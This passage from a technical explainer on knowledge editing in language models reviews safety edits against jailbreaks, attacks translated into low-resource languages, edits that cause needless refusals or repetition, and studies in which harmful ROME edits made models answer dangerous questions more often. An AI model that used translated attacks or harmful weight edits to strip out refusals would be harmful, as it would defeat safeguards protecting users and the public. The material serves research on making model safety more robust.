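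Dong and colleagues therefore counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as "failures" and chose the setting with the fewest. For DINM, the best learning rate was ten times higher on Qwen2-7B than on Mistral-7B, and the best number of steps ranged from 2 on Mistral-7B to 14 on Llama2-7B. An operator would have to repeat this search for every model, and the settings it finds might not stay effective for long. When Dong and colleagues tested their chosen settings on a different set of English attacks, the edits worked less well than during tuning.

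An adaptor can fail in the same way on the prompts it matches, because a badly trained value can break an answer as thoroughly as a badly trained matrix. However, the damage does not spread to other prompts.

### Ten unsafe cases in turn

A deployed model will face more than one attack. Dong and colleagues used DINM to edit a model on ten unsafe cases from SafeEdit, applying each edit to the model produced by the previous one. After every edit, they tested the model on all ten cases. If the benefits of the edits accumulated, failures would fall steadily.

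| Model | What happened as edits accumulated |
|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2-7B | Early edits also stopped attacks not yet edited, but failures rose again beyond eight edits |
| Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B | Repetition increased sharply |
| Ministral-8B | Little repetition, but edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers increased |

With only ten cases, one changed answer moves the failure rate by ten percentage points. The researchers also tested only one random order. They argue that a robust method should not depend on the order, so one bad sequence is enough to show a weakness. That argument applies to the five models that failed, but Llama2-7B's success on one sequence is much weaker evidence that it would cope with ten other cases, or with the same ten in a different order. The tuning may also have affected the results, since the researchers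 chose each model's setting for single edits, and a model might withstand more edits with a gentler setting.

### Nine languages

Attackers can translate a request into a language in which the model has had less safety training. Dong and colleagues took 100 attacks, 60 from SafeEdit and 40 from a multilingual safety test called LinguaSafe, and produced versions in English, Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the attacks and judged the answers.

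When the researchers edited and tested models in the same language, only DINM on Qwen2-7B worked consistently across all nine languages. DINM was less effective on the other models, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and in some languages it made Ministral less safe. FT-M was generally weaker than DINM and also sometimes made a model less safe. Edits made in English mostly failed to make models safer in the other languages, except for DINM on Qwen2-7B.

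For Qwen2-7B, two bilingual annotators also checked the answers in English and Chinese and agreed with Gemini at least 95% of the time. Their counts of unsafe answers, out of 100, were as follows.

| | English attacks, edit in English | Chinese attacks, edit in Chinese | Chinese attacks, edit in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| After DINM | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After FT-M | 29 | 82 | 41 |

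Dong and colleagues find little sign that FT-M's effects carry over between languages, yet in the FT-M row here, an English edit protected against Chinese attacks far better than a Chinese edit did. Some of the apparent protection may be pseudo-detoxification, because these counts leave out repetition and Qwen2-7B tends to repeat itself under FT-M.

All these samples are small. Even a perfect score on 50 attacks is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. The large differences between models are unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact rankings could be.

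### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also write fluent refusals and still be useless if it refuses every request. Wang and colleagues attribute Mistral-7B's apology in response to the question about the International Criminal Court to overfitting, in which the edited model tends to give answers that resemble the refusal in its training example, whatever the question.

In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this side effect more directly. They gave each model harmless instructions before and after a safety edit and scored how similar the two answers were in meaning. A low score shows that an ordinary user would notice the edit, but it does not prove that the model refused, since repetition also lowers the score.

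Their own method, ToxEdit, is an adaptor. It works in three steps.

1. At one layer, a simple classifier reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token and decides whether the request is harmful. The researchers trained it on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts from SafeEdit, and placed it at the layer where it performed best.
2. ToxEdit copies that layer's second MLP matrix and trains the copy to give a safe answer to a harmful prompt, with a safety instruction in front.
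3. Harmful prompts go through the edited copy and all others through the original matrix.

The copied matrix resembles WISE, but the router detects harm in general instead of a match with a stored edit. The comparison below covers chat versions of three models. Each cell gives the average defence generalisation, in per cent, followed by the similarity of answers to harmless instructions, out of 100.

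| Method | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33 / – | 44 / – | 21 / – |
| FT-L | 91 / 65 | 68 / 76 | 20 / 95 |
| DINM | 99 / 4 | 87 / 14 | 74 / 66 |
| WISE | 78 / 61 | 58 / 75 | 25 / 83 |
| ToxEdit | 99 / 95 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 95 |

DINM's result on LLaMA3-8B is close to a worst case, because it has the best safety score in the table even though the model lost almost all of its normal answers. Fluency on harmless requests fell from 7.89 to 1.20. This suggests repetition more than polite refusals, which matches what Dong and colleagues saw in Llama3-8B. The trivia score fell only from 64.8% to 63.0%. Trivia answers are a few words long, so a model can get them right even if it can't hold a conversation.

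High similarity can also be misleading. FT-L barely changed Mistral's harmless answers, but it didn't make the model any safer against new attacks.

Lu and colleagues then removed ToxEdit's router from LLaMA3-8B, so that every prompt went through the edited matrix. This turns the adaptor into a weight edit and changes nothing else. Defence generalisation rose from 98.6% to 99.3%, but similarity on harmless instructions fell from 95 to 7 and fluency from 8.07 to 2.47. The test is somewhat unfair to weight edits, because ToxEdit trains the edited matrix without a penalty for changing ordinary answers and relies on the router to protect them. But DINM includes such a penalty and did no better on this model.

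Adaptors avoid unnecessary refusals only as far as the router can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. WISE, also an adaptor, changed the answers to harmless instructions about as much as FT-L did on LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA2-7B. ToxEdit's router did much better, but it learned from 6,000 labelled prompts, whereas DINM uses one attack. When the researchers left attack prompts out of the classifier's training, the share of safe answers when the edited question appeared in other attack prompts fell from 99% to 76%, and answers to harmless instructions changed more.

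The attacks in the test also came from SafeEdit, so ToxEdit's scores are weak evidence of how well it handles attacks in an unfamiliar style. Even with its full training, ToxEdit lowered LLaMA2's summary score from 22.3 to 19.4. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because the edited model refused to summarise some of the articles.

### Facts that follow from an edit, and facts beside it

Factual edits also have side effects. If an edit changes a model's answer about who is president of Mexico, its answer about where the president was born should change too, but its answer about the country's capital should not. An editing method can fail to update the birthplace or can wrongly change the capital.

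Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit "ripple effects". *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) cites Cohen and colleagues' finding that current editing methods do not produce these effects consistently. The weak scores on multi-step questions in HalluEditBench are consistent with that finding.

Takahashi and colleagues studied the opposite failure, damage to facts that should have stayed the same. Nobody has a full list of the facts a real language model has learned, so they trained models on facts they had invented. They made up 200 entities and 50 relations, gave each five names, and linked the entities in two different networks. In one, any two entities were equally likely to be linked. In the other, a few entities had many links and most had few, as in the real world. They then trained small GPT-2-style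 models, with 6, 12 or 24 layers, until the models completed about 99% of the facts correctly.

The researchers used ROME to give one fact at a time a new object, then checked related facts. Facts with the same relation but a different subject stayed intact in at least 99% of cases, while other facts about the edited subject did so far less often.

| Network and model | Other facts about the subject still answered correctly | Correct object still more probable than the edit's new object |
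|---|---|---|
| Even links, 6 layers | 57% | 77% |
| Even links, 12 layers | 40% | 90% |
| Even links, 24 layers | 36% | 84% |
| Uneven links, 6 layers | 48% | 83% |
| Uneven links, 12 layers | 25% | 82% |
| Uneven links, 24 layers | 17% | 49% |

ROME's design explains much of this. In these models the subject always comes before the relation, so all facts about a subject share the same key and receive the same new value. Takahashi and colleagues confirmed that the update changed the edited layer's output more for facts about the same subject than for facts with the same relation.

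The two columns also show that a common way of scoring locality can understate damage. In the 12-layer model with uneven links, the right object remained more probable than the new one for 82% of the neighbouring facts, but the model answered only 25% of them correctly. For at least 57% of these facts, therefore, a third object had become more probable than the right one. Tests in the style of CounterFact miss this kind of error because they compare only the right and new objects. They also use prompts about other subjects with the same relation, where ROME did least harm.

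In the network with uneven links, edits to well-connected subjects lowered overall accuracy more than edits to other subjects. This may be partly because more facts are attached to them and can be lost. The effect still matters to an operator who wants to edit a fact about, say, a common chemical.

Editing invented three-token facts in small models is very different from editing a chatbot. However, in HalluEditBench, which used real chat models, most techniques also changed many answers about the edited subject.

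An adaptor should avoid this damage, because the original weights handle any question outside the scope of the stored edit. But a false match can still cause it, as GRACE's results on Llama2 in HalluEditBench suggest. Adaptors have more trouble producing ripple effects, because the frozen model still answers related questions from the old fact. SERAC can do somewhat better, since its second model takes the edit as text and can reason from it, if the router matches the related question to the edit.

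### Weaker refusals after other edits

Correcting a model's facts might also make it more willing to answer harmful questions. The study most often associated with this worry, *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* by Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), tested harmful edits rather than ordinary corrections. The researchers used ROME to teach chat models a harmful answer to a harmful question, such as how to destroy a city with nuclear weapons, and then asked other harmful questions. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were unethical.

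For Llama-2-7B after a single edit, averaging the published scores over topics gives these shares of unethical answers.

| Set of questions | Same topic as the edit | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| NicheHazardQA, six sensitive topics | 28% before, 59% after | 31% before, 34% after |
| HarmfulQA, ten school and university subjects | 22% before, 25% after | 22% before, 22% after |

The effect was large on sensitive topics and mostly limited to them. For weapons technology, the share of unethical answers rose from 35% to 74%. Questions on the same topic often mention the same or similar subjects, so the effect may spread through the mechanism Takahashi and colleagues describe, in which editing one fact affects others about its subject.

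The paper mostly emphasises the share of answers that turned from ethical to unethical, which makes the effect on other topics look bigger than it was. In NicheHazardQA, about 14% of answers on other topics changed this way, but about 12% changed from unethical to ethical. The effect also depended on the model and the method. On the same six topics, the share of unethical answers rose from 30% to 33% in Mistral-7B, from 16% to 24% in Gemma-7B, and from 28% to 35% in Llama-2-7B when MEMIT replaced ROME.

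A test of general ability would not have revealed any of this. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, was 46.9% before an edit using a third set of harmful questions and 46.8% after it.

In *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), from the same group, reported a more dramatic result. They asked Llama-2-7B to answer harmful questions in pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. After ROME edits, the share of harmful answers rose from 18.9% to 56.7%, and to 65.7% when the prompt included examples. The direction of the change depended on both the layer edited and the topic. Edits to higher layers generally made harmful answers rarer for biotechnology and social media but more common for cyber security and finance. Banerjee's thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise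 and Safe* (2025), includes the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the result.

Edits with harmless content are a better test of this worry than harmful ones. In *Safety Arithmetic* (2024), Hazra, Layek and colleagues separate the two and call the effect of harmless edits on safety "unintentional". They collected a set of harmless edits, NoIntentEdit, that can make Llama-2-7B less safe when applied with ROME. They chose the edits for this effect, so the set doesn't show how often it happens. They also propose a repair that estimates the weight changes that training on harmful answers would cause, subtracts the largest of them from the edited layer and its neighbours, and adds a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards safe answers.

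In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied ordinary factual edits from zsRE and CounterFact one after another, mainly to Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Scores on two safety tests fell after a few dozen edits, even in instruction-tuned models. The abstract calls the loss of safety significant, but the results section says only that editing compromises safety "to some extent".

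In ToxiGen, a model sorts statements into toxic and non-toxic, and in TruthfulQA it picks true answers from a list, so neither test involves refusing a request. A fall in these scores may reflect a general loss of ability more than a new tendency to help with harm. Many of the edited models scored better again at 100 edits, which is hard to explain as a recovery of safety. A badly damaged model that guesses between two classes is right about half the time, so guessing could raise a score that had been below 50%. There is therefore much weaker evidence that unrelated edits reduce refusals than that harmful edits do.

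An adaptor is best placed to avoid this side effect. The model's refusals come from its frozen weights, so a codebook of corrected facts doesn't change them for prompts that match no entry. If an operator stored a harmful answer in the codebook, by mistake or on purpose, the model would still return it, but the answer should affect other prompts on the topic only if they fall within the deferral radius.

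## What happens as edits accumulate

Operators find errors one at a time, so they would edit a deployed model repeatedly, each time starting from the weights left by the last edit. A weight edit that works well on its own can ruin a model when it is one of many. The long runs described here edited facts or, in one of GRACE's tasks, the classification of court documents, and none used safety edits. Runs of successive safety edits are much shorter, such as DINM's ten unsafe cases and DELMAN's four edits.

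### Why a stream of weight edits fails

ROME and MEMIT protect the original model's associations through the matrix C, which they estimate once from that model's keys. C contains nothing about later edits, so the formula gives no special protection to the facts they add.

In the two-dimensional example, ROME made the key (1, 1) return (1, 3) instead of (1, 1), which also moved the output for the key (0, 1) by 1.6. Suppose a second edit restores that output to (0, 1). ROME does this by adding a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, −1.6) to the weights. The first key then returns (1, 1.4), undoing four fifths of the first edit.

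AlphaEdit and some other methods also protect the keys of earlier edits. If ROME did this here by adding the first edit's key to C, the layer would return (1, 1.72) for that key after the second edit. More of the first edit would survive, but the output for the common key (1, 0) would be off by 0.72 instead of 0.4. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which gives it more room to avoid such conflicts, but it also has far more keys.

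Repeated edits can also increase the matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues derive upper limits on the norm after t edits. The limit rises in proportion to t for methods that ignore earlier edits, and with the logarithm of t for methods that protect earlier keys. It stays constant if the editor solves all the edits together in one batch.

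A matrix with a single entry, initially zero, shows the difference. One old association maps the key 1 to the value 0, and every edit is meant to map that key to 1. The editor measures the gap on the original matrix, so the gap is 1 each time. The table gives the value of the entry.

| Edits | Ignoring earlier edits | Protecting earlier keys | All edits in one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
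| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

The batch solution approaches the requested value of 1. The other two overshoot because they keep correcting a gap that earlier edits have already closed. This is a worst case because all the edits push in the same direction. Corrections to unrelated facts point in different directions and partly cancel out. Safety edits that all write the same refusal might come closer to the worst case.

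### Single edits that break a model

Some edits do serious damage immediately. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied constrained fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7B, restarting from the original weights for each edit. Running full benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. In a separate check, models with higher perplexity consistently did worse on other tasks.

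When ROME made CounterFact edits, GPT-2 XL collapsed 77 times, GPT-J 85 times and Llama2-7B 21 times. These counts are well under 1% of the 21,919 statements in CounterFact, but the damage was severe. In GPT-J's worst case, perplexity rose from 50 to more than 184,000. Its accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, fell from 75% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

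These edits look harmless. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in an edit that named IBM as the creator of Minecraft. In Llama2-7B, it was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." The researchers then had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 new edits with common one-word subjects, and 469 of them (34%) pushed GPT-2 XL over the threshold.

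A locality test may miss such a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It got a perfect locality score, but it raised the model's perplexity from 68 to 6,275 and left PIQA accuracy at only 55%. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto and scored zero on locality, but perplexity stayed at 68 and PIQA accuracy was 71%. Locality tests for a single edit use too few prompts to represent everything a model can do. Measuring perplexity on a small set of ordinary sentences is an extra check that takes little compute.

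Yang and colleagues then made edits in sequence, using the 107 facts that had caused a collapse in at least one model and 107 ordinary ones. Llama2-7B had a perplexity of 37.3 before editing, and the table gives its perplexity afterwards.

| Method | After 107 ordinary edits | After 107 hard edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.5 | 119 billion |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 |
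| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 |

Constrained fine-tuning and MEND broke the model regardless of which facts they edited, whereas ordinary edits with ROME left it almost unharmed. On hard edits, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed in fewer than 60 steps. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was an exception, with a final perplexity of 73, but only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded.

### A fault in ROME's code

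In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) call an edit that suddenly destroys a model's abilities a "disabling edit". They found that disabling edits change the weights far more than normal edits do. ROME's formula gives no obvious reason for such large changes, and they traced the cause to the published code.

The formula uses one key, k, averaged over copies of the prompt with random prefixes. In two places, the code instead used k°, the key from the prompt without a prefix:

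change = (v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive when the same key is used throughout, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, which makes the change very large. In the two-dimensional example, if k is (1, 1) and k° is (1, −0.2), the denominator falls from 1.25 to 0.05. The code then adds 16 and 64 to the second row of the matrix, whereas the correct formula adds 0.4 and 1.6. The prompt without a prefix still returns exactly (1, 3), so the edit counts as a success even though it badly distorts the output for other keys.

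This may explain why common one-word subjects at the start of a prompt were so dangerous. Such a word has no text before it in the plain prompt but does in the prefixed copies, so its two keys may differ more than usual. Gupta and colleagues tested only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, so their work doesn't explain Llama2-7B's problems with full stops.

Two corrected versions of ROME are r-ROME, which uses the averaged key everywhere, and p-ROME, which uses the plain key everywhere. The table gives efficacy, generalisation and locality as percentages for 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

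| Version | Each edit on a fresh model | All 5,000 edits in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 99.9 / 96.3 / 75.8 | 62.4 / 59.1 / 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 99.7 / 99.1 / 80.6 | 97.9 / 96.2 / 59.5 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 / 97.0 / 80.0 | 99.9 / 94.1 / 52.6 |

The correction prevented the sudden collapses but not the gradual damage. With r-ROME, locality was 80.6% for single edits and 59.5% after the sequence, while random choice would give about 50%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that general ability still declines over a long run of edits and that the updates keep growing. The fault may also have contributed to ROME's earlier failures, such as GPT-J's scores of about 50% on every measure after 10,000 successive edits.

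### How many edits a model survives

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li and colleagues tested how general ability changes as edits build up, using benchmarks of exam questions, common sense, arithmetic and reading comprehension. Most methods preserved Llama2-7B's abilities only up to about 20 edits. KN, which alters individual neurons, damaged the model within ten edits, while PMET, a refinement of MEMIT, did little harm even after hundreds. The abilities declined at roughly the same rate.

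The researchers also made 10,000 successive edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET to models including Llama and GPT-2 XL. The edited models then returned an empty string or random characters, whatever the input.

The limit of about 20 edits does not always hold, even for the same model. Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary ROME edits with almost no loss, whereas Li and colleagues report marked damage from ROME beyond 20 edits to the same model. A chance edit that breaks the model on its own is unlikely to explain the difference, because only about one CounterFact edit in a thousand did this to Llama2-7B. Differences in settings are a more likely reason, and Li and colleagues warn that these can change the results considerably.

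Their results for MEND are unclear, because the paper in one place groups it with ROME among the methods that degrade sharply and in others describes it as preserving the model's abilities. Yang and colleagues found that MEND failed in long runs, as did Liu and colleagues, who saw it fail after 300 edits to LLaMA3-8B.

In a comparison of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models lost less ability when edited with ROME. Size made no clear difference to the damage from MEMIT. Instruction-tuned models declined more slowly than base models in most cases, but they still lost ability after more than 20 edits with some methods.

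### Damage to the strongest directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, examined which parts of a weight matrix repeated edits damage. They used singular value decomposition to write the matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to inputs along one direction vᵢ and produces an output along another, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ sets the strength of that response, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest.

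The researchers first rebuilt MLP matrices in LLaMA3-8B from only the strongest terms, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 63% of its original performance on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, though lucky guesses may account for part of that figure because the tasks have only two or three possible answers. The researchers then added random changes of equal size to different groups of terms. Changes to the strongest group sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest had little effect.

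To see how editing affects these terms, the researchers made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and GLUE scores held steady in the early rounds, fell rapidly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. By then the strongest directions had rotated by almost 90 degrees.

The overall measure of similarity to the original strong terms dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds, so the timing alone does not show that these rotations caused the collapse.

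Better evidence comes from REVIVE, their method for blocking damage to the strongest directions. It takes the update that another editor proposes and expresses it in terms of the original matrix's directions:

ΔW = sum of αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over all i and j

It then sets αᵢⱼ to zero if either uᵢ or vⱼ is among the protected directions, and applies the rest of the update. The edit can therefore use only the weaker directions.

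Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in rounds of 100, with and without REVIVE. Without it, the model's GLUE scores were near zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and collapsed after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their GLUE performance after all 10,000 edits. MEMIT's success rate on the edited zsRE questions was 83.5% with REVIVE and 0.1% without it.

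REVIVE did not protect neighbouring facts nearly as well. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT and REVIVE, LLaMA3-8B preferred the correct answer on 62% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 90% before editing and 48% with MEMIT alone. A model can therefore score well on general language tests even though many individual facts have changed.

REVIVE also limited the growth of the weight matrix. In one layer of GPT-J, the matrix had a norm of 106 before editing. MEMIT alone raised it to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and 20,947 after 10,000. With REVIVE, it reached only 163. Under MEMIT alone, the norm grew roughly in proportion to the number of edits, consistent with the worst case that Liu and colleagues derived for methods that ignore earlier edits.

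### Allowing for what earlier edits have done

Liu and colleagues started from the observation that edits do much less harm when applied in a single batch than one at a time. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, but a batch of 10,000 left the model working. Batching may also be why AlphaEdit lasted until 8,000 edits in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, since 8,000 edits in rounds of 100 take only 80 updates. An operator may therefore get more out of weight editing by collecting corrections and applying them together, but this is not an option for urgent faults.

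Their solution changes one term in the update. Let W₀ be the original matrix and Δ the total change from earlier edits, so that the current matrix is W₀ + Δ. A new edit has key k and value v, and the gap on the original matrix is r = v − W₀k. Let A be the matrix C plus kkᵀ for every edited key, including the new one. In the account that Liu and colleagues give, a method that protects earlier keys adds

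r kᵀA⁻¹

to the weights. They replace this with

(r − Δk) kᵀA⁻¹

The new term, Δk, is what earlier edits already contribute to the output for this key. Subtracting it leaves only the part of the gap that those edits have not closed. In the single-entry example, the first edit raises the entry to 1/2. The second edit then adds 1/6, giving 2/3, which is the batch solution for two edits. Without the subtraction, it would add 1/3, giving 5/6. Liu and colleagues prove that the sequential and batch solutions match after every edit.

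The corrected gap equals v − (W₀ + Δ)k, the error on the current matrix. An editor that already measures each error on the edited matrix makes this subtraction automatically, so the size of the gain depends on how researchers implement the older methods. The editor must also take every key and value from a saved copy of the original model, because damage from earlier edits can otherwise distort the targets of later ones.

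The table gives results for Qwen3-8B after sequences of single edits with the corrected version of MEMIT. Values in the first three rows and the two ability tests are percentages.

| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | zsRE, 1,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Rewordings | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
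| Unrelated prompts | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| MMLU exam questions | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Sentiment classification | 83.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| Norm of the layer 4 matrix | 170 | 212 | 168 | 208 |
| Norm of the layer 8 matrix | 191 | 214 | 191 | 209 |

General ability fell by only a few points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, but the published table has no row for the unedited model, so it does not show how much the first 1,000 edits reduced it. The norms are stable compared with the nearly 200-fold growth that MEMIT caused in GPT-J, but the norm in layer 4 still rose by about a quarter, which a constant upper limit allows as long as the norm stays below it. The proof also assumes that keys and gaps stay within fixed bounds, but Liu and colleagues note that both can grow with the weights when a model is close to collapse.

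The way an operator computes the update also affects speed and retention. The fastest version updates A⁻¹ from its previous value, which avoids a large matrix inversion for each edit. It made 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in about 9 hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary MEMIT. But rounding errors build up as edits accumulate, and on Qwen3-8B this version retained only 81.2% of the CounterFact edits. The 91.3% in the table matches a slower version that calculates the full change from the original weights each time.

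The exact match with batch editing also requires each layer to have an independent target. In ordinary MEMIT, an edit to one layer changes the keys in the layers above. Liu and colleagues found that their update still worked in that setting on Qwen3-8B. When they recomputed the target values on the edited model, success after 10,000 edits was 93.8% on CounterFact and 98.3% on zsRE, compared with 92.1% and 91.3% for a true batch.

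Other methods keep the same update rule and trim each change afterwards, for example by deleting its smallest entries. In tests with a version of AlphaEdit that did not account for earlier edits, four such methods delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. REVIVE, which was not one of the four, also filters updates computed by another editor, but its 10,000 edits were applied in only 100 updates.

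### Long streams in GRACE's codebook

GRACE avoids this kind of damage because it never changes the weights. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested it on T5 with a stream of 1,000 edits. Afterwards, the model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the edits and 0.69 on its original test data, down from 0.72 before editing. This small loss suggests that some stored radii covered questions that needed no correction.

The 137 keys in this stream covered about seven edits each on average, whereas the biographies edited in GPT2-XL needed nearly one key per edit (1,341 keys for 1,392 edits). When every correction is different, storage grows almost in proportion to the number of edits.

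In LLaMA3-8B, 10,000 different corrections to the second MLP matrix would add about 2.3% to the model's size, and 100,000 would add 23%. Liu and colleagues' method needs about 5 gigabytes of saved matrices to edit five layers, whereas 10,000 GRACE entries at the same precision would take about 0.7 gigabytes. Storage therefore matters little until the codebook is far larger than in these tests.

Deployment may be a bigger problem. Li and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that models with added components such as GRACE's could not run directly on standard high-speed serving software, including vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. An operator would have to adapt the software or accept slower answers.

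Liu and colleagues compared their update with several adaptors after 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3. MEMOIR, one of the adaptors, writes each edit to a small subset of weights in an added memory. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
| WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| MEMOIR | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 |
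| SERAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| AlphaEdit with the corrected update | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |

The scores on unrelated prompts look low because they measure how often the model's top prediction is the reference answer, and even an unedited model often predicts something else. GRACE's 21.6% is probably close to the unedited model's score, so the corrected weight edit did little measurable harm on these prompts.

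SERAC's score of zero is suspicious, since Rizwan and colleagues found that it retained 99% of 2,000 CounterFact edits on a similar model. The settings or the training of its classifier may explain the score. The comparison also did not test free generation, where GRACE did far worse.

Even on this favourable measure, GRACE retained all 10,000 edits but applied them to only about one in seven rewordings. The corrected version of AlphaEdit lost some of its edits but covered five times as many rewordings.

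## Whether edits survive later training and attempts at recovery

Developers often train a model again after editing it, for example to adapt it to a new task. The loss of earlier edits during this training is called edit decay. A safety edit also has to withstand people who try to restore the old behaviour. The studies described here edited facts in open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A brief search found no study that fine-tuned a model after a safety edit. Dong and colleagues came closest, but they varied the settings of the edit and did not train the model afterwards.

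### Fine-tuning an edited model

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. They applied up to 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then trained the models on unrelated data, mostly commonsense questions. For this training they used full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and also LoRA and DoRA, a LoRA variant that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. The table gives the percentage of successful zsRE edits.

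| Method and model | Edits | Before training | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 1,000 | 99.10 | 84.53 | 85.31 | 98.74 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | 96.63 | 66.52 | 67.83 | 89.38 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 1,000 | 77.85 | 43.51 | 45.18 | 81.22 |
| MEMIT, Llama2-7B | 1,000 | 51.38 | 46.52 | 46.00 | 10.22 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 1,000 | 99.31 | 84.74 | 81.70 | 98.98 |
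| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 10,000 | 89.81 | 49.97 | 23.64 | 74.62 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1,000 | 93.13 | 54.52 | 55.11 | 24.74 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama2-7B | 1,000 | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |

Full fine-tuning removed most edits to Llama2 but left most edits to GPT-J in place. On GPT-2 XL, it removed most of AlphaEdit's edits but left MEMIT's in place. AlphaEdit's edits to Llama2 fell from 93.23% to 24.36% after full fine-tuning, a larger drop than the one the paper calls the largest, which was to 50.45% after LoRA.

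Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA or DoRA. This is true on average across the three models, but not for GPT-J. They also conclude that DoRA removes slightly more edits than LoRA, but this ranking is unreliable because the LoRA and DoRA columns appear to be swapped in the table of relative losses it is based on.

Models also usually lost more edits when trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, than when trained on the commonsense questions. When GPT-J received 100 MEMIT edits and was then trained with DoRA, 75.6% of the edits succeeded after training on HotpotQA and 89.9% after training on the commonsense questions. The researchers suspect that training data rich in facts does more damage to edited facts.

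The CounterFact results give some idea of what replaces a lost edit. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits and full fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 21.9% of cases. Meng and colleagues measured 22.2% for the unedited model, so the old preferences had apparently returned. Llama2 preferred the new answer in 48.6% of cases, compared with 20% before any edit. That is close to a coin toss, which suggests that training had weakened the old answers as well as the new ones. (For MEMIT on Llama2, the published row for 1,000 CounterFact edits repeats the zsRE row exactly, so it is probably a copying error.)

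### Counting the edits that fail

A success rate can hide losses if some edits start to work only after training. Cheng and colleagues therefore define the Edit Flip Ratio:

EFR = (edits that succeeded before training and failed after it) / (edits that succeeded before training)

Suppose 90 of 100 edits succeed at first. Later training breaks 20 of them, while 5 of the 10 failed edits start working. The success rate falls by 15 percentage points, from 90% to 75%, but the flip ratio is 20/90, or 22%.

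Some edits take effect only after fine-tuning. One edit was meant to make a model give English, not French, as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterwards. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed another edit that conflicted with this one.

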